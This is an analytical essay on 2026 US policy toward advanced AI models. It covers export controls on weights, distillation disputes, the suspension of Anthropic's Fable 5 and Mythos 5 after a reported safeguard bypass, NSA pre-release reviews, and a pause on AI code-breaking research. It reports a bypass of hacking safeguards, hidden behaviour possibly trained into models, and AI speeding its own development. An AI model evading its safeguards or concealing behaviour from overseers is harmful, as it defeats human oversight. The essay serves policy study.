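American export rules do not cover "published" technology and software, meaning material available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. This exemption lets a scientist post a paper on training methods online without checking who will read it, and it fits NSDD-189, Reagan's 1985 directive on open research. Emailing unpublished details of a controlled technology to a colleague in China, however, may be an export that needs a licence.

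The control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is better known for its limits on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied it to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse a licence outside the United States and 18 close allies. The bureau reasoned that weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly and that a single leak could be impossible to reverse. The control did not cover foreign employees of American companies, whereas a June 2026 order on two Anthropic models did.

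The bureau's reasoning applies more strongly to weights that anyone can download, but the bureau exempted those "for now". No known open model had reached the threshold, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Small groups also used open models for safety research and products such as translation apps. The exemption therefore depended partly on open models remaining weaker than closed ones.

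The bureau also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. As the National Law Review pointed out, the threshold would rise as open models improved. If a laboratory published a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, any closed model trained with less than that would become exempt. A closed version of the open model would also be exempt if its extra training used no more than a quarter of that amount, or 10²⁶ operations, which was the original threshold for an entire model. A release from a rival country such as China could loosen American controls in this way.

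The rule gave developers a reason to publish their models' weights, but a weak one for most American companies. A company that sells access to a model would lose much of that income by giving the weights away, usually more than it would lose by being refused a licence. The incentive was stronger for companies that make their money elsewhere, such as from chips or advertising. It also applied to foreign developers, because the rule covered closed models trained in other countries on chips made with American technology, so a developer in Abu Dhabi could avoid needing a US licence by publishing its weights.

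Nobody found out whether developers would respond this way. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the Commerce Department's May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule also covered the control on weights. The decision did not repeal the rule, however. After a ruling by GAO, Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule was still in effect and that the government had five years to bring a case. In March 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew a draft that would have repealed parts of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access finally abolished the diffusion rule. Officials had given commercial and diplomatic reasons for dropping it, which left open whether weights need controlling.

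### The 2024 assessment

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published the Biden administration's main assessment of open weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) quotes its advice that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". The agency also admitted that it could not tell whether the risks would eventually exceed the benefits. The government would monitor open models and consider acting if the danger grew.

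The assessment was about marginal risk, the danger that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. This risk looked small in 2024. Dahlgren cites exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one.

Dahlgren, writing for a Washington think tank, also argued that open models could strengthen American defence. The Pentagon can run them on its own secure computers and hire any contractor to adapt them, so it does not depend on one supplier. The Army had already paid for this kind of independence when it rejected an aircraft bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a company that would hand over all the technical data needed for maintenance.

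Dahlgren asked whether limits on open models would resemble limits on nuclear exports or the old limits on cryptography. Like cryptography, weights are easy to copy and available from foreign suppliers. But the worst harm they could do, such as helping someone make a pandemic virus, is closer to that of pathogen research.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping weights secret protects a model only partly, because a rival can learn from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. Each question may look like one from an ordinary customer, so a company trying to stop this has to look for patterns across many accounts.

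Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Like the new chip rules, the effort gives private companies a reason to watch their customers more closely.

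The dispute became much more heated in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The Treasury Secretary said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories, and there were reports of a renewed effort to ban Chinese models.

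Distillation is a common and often legitimate way to improve a model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Axios reports that advocates of open models say treating distillation as theft could restrict open models in practice, including those built independently. A company may decide not to use a model if it cannot prove where the model's training data came from.

### The dispute of July 2026

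By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. He also objected to calling Chinese models "tainted" because of unproven allegations of theft. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed out that American companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had taken a Chinese model, trained it further on their own data and run it without sending anything to China.

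On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions". It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia also gains from every new model that needs chips.

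These interests fit Leicht's account of who promotes securitization and who resists it, but they do not explain why OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, signed a few days later. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, suggests that they signed because coverage had come to focus on their absence. OpenAI said Chinese progress was no argument against openness, but it still wanted a national framework for testing models.

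Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company had "never advocated for a ban", and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He feared most that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI, and thought the most dangerous such model might be one trained in secret for an army. Publishing weights has little effect on that danger. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them either. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

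Masnick objected that these proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. Their effect depends largely on how the tests work. If testers measure what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, a capable open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passes. Such a test would in effect restrict open weights, though the restriction might still be justified if the abilities were dangerous enough.

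### Irreversible release and outside scrutiny

The best argument for restriction is that nobody can take back a published model. A company that discovers a criminal using its closed model can shut the account, and can correct a fault for all users at once. The developer of an open model can do neither. Users can also cheaply train away an open model's safeguards, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that even well-meaning users may weaken them by accident when they adapt the model. The think tank proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness as developers provide more evidence of safety.

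Supporters of open weights reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models they can examine and run themselves. Outsiders can check an open model for faults its developer missed, whereas users of a closed model have to trust the company. Closed weights can also be stolen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Supporters also argue that competition keeps prices down and prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on.

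Which side is right may depend on how quickly people can repair the damage. In computer security, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and distribute a fix within days, so keeping a model closed for a few months while defenders use it could help a lot. Amodei argued that biology is different, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. If so, a short delay would give little protection. Officials could reasonably allow one model's release and oppose another's, depending on the test results.

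Restrictions that apply only in the United States are weaker because models and research are also available from abroad. One capable laboratory can publish what the others withhold, as Joliot's did with fission research in 1939. Still, far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could write encryption software in the 1990s, so an agreement among the main AI countries might be easier to enforce. Amodei thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since an engineered disease would threaten it too.

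### Chinese models in American companies

In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They argued that a model could be even harder to trace and replace, because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

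The companies they examined had ordinary reasons for using these models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash had signed the July letter.

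The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that downloads a model can run it indefinitely without the developer's help, and the developer cannot see the company's data. But a model could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a business that relies on free updates could suffer if they stop. The chairmen noted that some Chinese licences already required large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

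The chairmen's evidence on hacking is more serious. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber-attacks without human help. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged Zhipu's model the best at cyber tasks of any open model yet released. The chairmen also cited public reports that someone had broken into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Officials had promised in 2024 to watch for this kind of heightened risk.

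Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring lists of the AI components in products, and building an American open-weight alternative. The first two could reduce dependence and the risk of hidden faults, but they would not stop a hacker from downloading Zhipu's model. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, and it still published. The third recommendation would make national security a reason to have more open models, as long as they were American.

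### How much laboratories disclose

Open weights are only one part of open research. A company can publish a model's weights without revealing what data it used, or describe its methods in detail while keeping the weights secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power and how people used the models after release.

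Part of the fall may not be real, because the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. However, Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the new entrants cannot explain. Meta had published the weights of its leading models for years, so publishing weights evidently does not guarantee openness about anything else.

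The evidence from published papers is more encouraging. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found a move towards open practices. This matters because other scientists often need code and data to check empirical work, which made up 94% of the 2024 papers. But a study of published papers leaves out whatever companies chose not to publish, so it can find growing openness even if a growing share of the most important work is kept private.

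Some evidence, though old, suggests that companies are withholding more AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers suggest that companies were moving to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing than conferences. The figures stop before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't show how much research companies have withheld since.

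### Commercial and security reasons for secrecy

Governments rarely classify private work, so most of the secrecy at AI laboratories is voluntary. Companies often give several reasons for it. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld the size, training data and methods of GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Commercial incentives seem to have a large effect on what AI companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the other nine on disclosing how they build their models. Fear of Chinese spies would presumably affect both groups, but corporate customers may insist on knowing what they are buying. Thirteen companies are too few to settle the matter, and the index does not measure why companies disclose what they do.

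A security or safety motive for secrecy is easiest to recognise when the secrecy hurts the company. In 2025 OpenAI publicly postponed an open model it had promised, citing safety concerns, and the developer of Mythos Preview gave up sales by not releasing it generally. Companies are more likely to have a commercial or legal motive for withholding training data, since a list of books and websites would help a foreign army very little but could help competitors and copyright lawyers. Both kinds of motive apply to training methods, because the discoveries that Aschenbrenner wants to keep from China are also the ones a company would hide from its American rivals. An outsider usually cannot tell which motive is stronger.

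## US control over the release of AI models in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off that night for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the order 18 days later, but the government has continued to examine new models before companies release them. As of October, it had not published the framework for these examinations.

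### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only three days earlier. They are the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws.

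Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. In export law, a foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian student in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

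An online service can usually tell which country a user is in, and Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic had no quick way to tell the Canadian student from an American classmate. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 that night. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks, and so did parts of the NSA, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

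### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger either. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account in a social media post the next day. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly".

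A reasonable argument for acting quickly in such a case is that officials can restore access to a closed model within days if they turn out to be wrong, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Officials also could not know on 12 June how much else the same bypass might unlock. In the commentary *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though it may also have been misguided or disproportionate.

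Anthropic had already given a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. Its later tests supported the claim that the danger was small. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack.

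If those results are right, the order kept very little from attackers. But they come from a company with a lot of money at stake and cover only the examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding is better evidence because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the public knows of it only through Anthropic.

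Some observers suspected the government of holding a grudge, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. The suspicion became less convincing two weeks later, when OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using, while OpenAI received a request before a public launch.

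### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

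The regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export inside the United States requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user receives a reply without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had long advised companies that remote use is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely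 unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The department's best reply is probably the risk of distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can copy part of Fable by collecting enough of its answers, then giving access begins to look like handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, which a computer produces from the source code programmers write and which people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. If that risk does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

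Rozenshtein found the government's authority more plausible. He suggested that certain answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon. This could justify requiring a licence for those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular kinds of answer.

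The government's legal case was probably strongest for excluding Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some employees work directly with the weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat the weights as technology in the ordinary legal sense. This part of the order could also do the most damage to American AI, since the leading laboratories depend on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of the excluded people might have been the ones needed to repair the fault.

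No court had settled these questions when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing Fable had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge with much less to decide. It had similarly dropped its case against *The Progressive* and changed its encryption rules before the rehearing of Bernstein's case. In November, the department restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres by requiring a licence for the chips, which are plainly exports.

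### How the controls ended

The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a list of "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July.

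*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. That same day, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which suggests that the government still saw them as a threat.

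Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. It made these promises while the government was deciding whether to let the company sell its main new product, though a company could reasonably want to do all this voluntarily. Anthropic had tested models with the government for nearly two years, and Amodei had argued shortly before the order that the state should be able to block dangerous releases.

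Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had tried to find out what standard the department was applying. In a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick 12 questions, including whether he had followed the notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. After he lifted the order, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

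### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also created a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software flaws. Trump presented the order as consistent with his policy of cutting regulation, and the order stated that it did not create a mandatory approval system.

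Anthropic let officials examine its new model, Fable, before the launch and worked with them to reduce the risks. Fable came out a week after Trump signed the order, so the government could not have had a full 30 days under the new arrangement, although Anthropic says officials helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be when a company that took part still faced export controls three days after the model's launch.

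*What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the order in practice created an involuntary approval system. The government had removed Fable from the market and then persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so any developer would know what might happen if it released a model over officials' objections. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step towards a repeatable process, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

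By October the administration had a framework for the reviews but had not released it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the last question because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

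The licensing label partly fits, because a developer needs the government's goodwill to release a powerful model. But ordinary licensing also gives applicants some protection. A drug company, for example, knows what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal. An AI developer outside the arrangement may not even know whether its model is covered, which is a bigger problem for a new company than for one whose staff meet officials every week.

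Officials may have good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Details of the tests could show attackers which abilities the government cannot detect, or help a developer train a model to pass without making it safer. These reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model. The computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was public, so any developer could work out whether it had to report.

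### The NSA's review of unreleased models

The NSA does much of the testing. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026, Axios) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. According to the same article, the government also asked laboratories to pause some research on breaking encryption.

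The report is important but hard to interpret. VandeHei does not name the models or say how many there were, and "pulled back" could include Fable and Mythos, which were already publicly known. A rejection might mean that officials forbade a release, or that they asked for better safeguards and the company released the model a month later. VandeHei could not establish why the government keeps these reviews secret. One reason may be that naming a rejected model would tell foreign spies which one was worth stealing. Secrecy also spares officials from defending a decision to the company's customers, as they had to in June.

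VandeHei approves of the arrangement and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. That is a strong argument for involving it. But the agency has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both jobs, but a flaw is of little use for spying once it has been disclosed and fixed. The same conflict divided the two sides of the agency over the phasorphone in 1978.

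Cryptographers had more protection under the voluntary review of the 1980s than AI developers have in 2026, because they could appeal to a panel and publish regardless of its advice. The public also learned how many papers the NSA had reviewed and how often it had objected. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI models, so outsiders cannot tell how often the NSA objects to one. They can test released models, but not those that officials have blocked without announcing it.

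### The supply-chain designation and two courts

Judges have examined the government's security claims about Anthropic much more closely in an earlier dispute, which began over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and its security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 officials asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Hegseth answered that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

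On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The think tank R Street notes that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

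The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In court, the government no longer defended its claim that Anthropic could secretly get into its software after the military had installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

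The remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, largely because it had criticised them in the press. Against this, Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it, and the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", though she accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security and that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

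The federal appeals court in Washington was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

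Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. The rulings also concern somewhat different factual questions. Anthropic cannot alter a model after the Pentagon has installed it, but it could in principle have trained hidden behaviour into the model beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that at a July hearing the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them properly. This is true of every developer's models. If a court accepts it as sufficient grounds, officials can designate any AI company they distrust, much as the secret surveillance court's reading of "relevant" covered every set of records.

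Lin's ruling shows that a court can test a security claim by asking what evidence officials had and whether they acted as if they believed the claim. But the ruling came six months after the designation. A company facing another order like the one in June could lose its customers, or agree to the government's terms, long before a judge saw any evidence.

### What outside evaluators can publish

AI companies, as well as governments, decide what the public learns about advanced models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Under terms the company described in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

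METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The finding is important because AI that speeds up its own development leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

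The reason given for the redaction is plausible. A description of which uses of AI save researchers the most time would be valuable to any competitor, and if Chinese laboratories copied those uses, the United States would lose some of its lead. The redaction also protects Anthropic's profits. Aschenbrenner would probably want more of the report kept secret.

METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked, such as that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers have some reason to believe the rest of an evaluator's report if it can publicly contradict the company it evaluates. The public relied on outsiders in a similar way in 1996, when the National Research Council's cryptography committee reported after classified briefings. But that committee advised on a policy that Congress could debate, whereas Anthropic decides what METR's readers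 may see. A disputes panel like the one cryptographers had in the 1980s could make that decision more independent without publishing the secrets.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI too can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anyone with access to these companies' released models can measure how quickly they improve from one version to the next. Checking how much of that improvement comes from AI doing the research requires the companies' internal records, and for now the public has to rely on METR's account of them.

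## The 2026 pause in AI research on code-breaking

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA went beyond examining unreleased models and asked American AI companies to stop research on code-breaking. Anthropic and OpenAI had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Those two companies and Google reportedly paused the research, and the public did not hear of the NSA's request until December.

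### From private findings to public reports

The talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

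Two unnamed people gave Reuters the fullest account of the pauses, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had held off such work since October. They also said that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei, writing the same day, could not tell whether every company had complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Some research may therefore be continuing in coordination with the agency.

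*NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) traces the news coverage from a report in The Information about OpenAI, to a New York Times report that the NSA had asked for the pause, and then to the Axios and Reuters articles of 6 December.

The confusion grew on 30 November, when Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the newest encryption standards. Rumours were already spreading that AI had broken encryption, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reminded readers that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any system in use. Outside cryptographers judged the lattice papers interesting but harmless to existing systems. The papers were unrelated to the weaknesses that worried the NSA, and their publication suggests that the pause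 did not cover all of Anthropic's cryptography work.

### Two warnings on the same day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the public-key encryption now in use. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption, and that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

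The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. They assessed at the time that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

Both texts can be accurate, because a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" might still be serious but some years away, or close but limited to a few systems. The NSA also wrote its guidance mainly for classified systems and their contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), while the three agencies were addressing the whole country. Foreign governments are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, which is a greater concern for classified systems because a military plan may still matter in twenty years, when a shopper's card number will have expired.

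Few people read the two texts so closely. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, brought forward their moves to newer encryption. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change over quickly. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed the faster transition. A mathematician interviewed for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

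### What the companies disclosed and withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

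The companies did not name the affected systems, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also left out how much computing power an attack would need, which is probably what someone responsible for a bank's computers would most want to know. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause in the statement.

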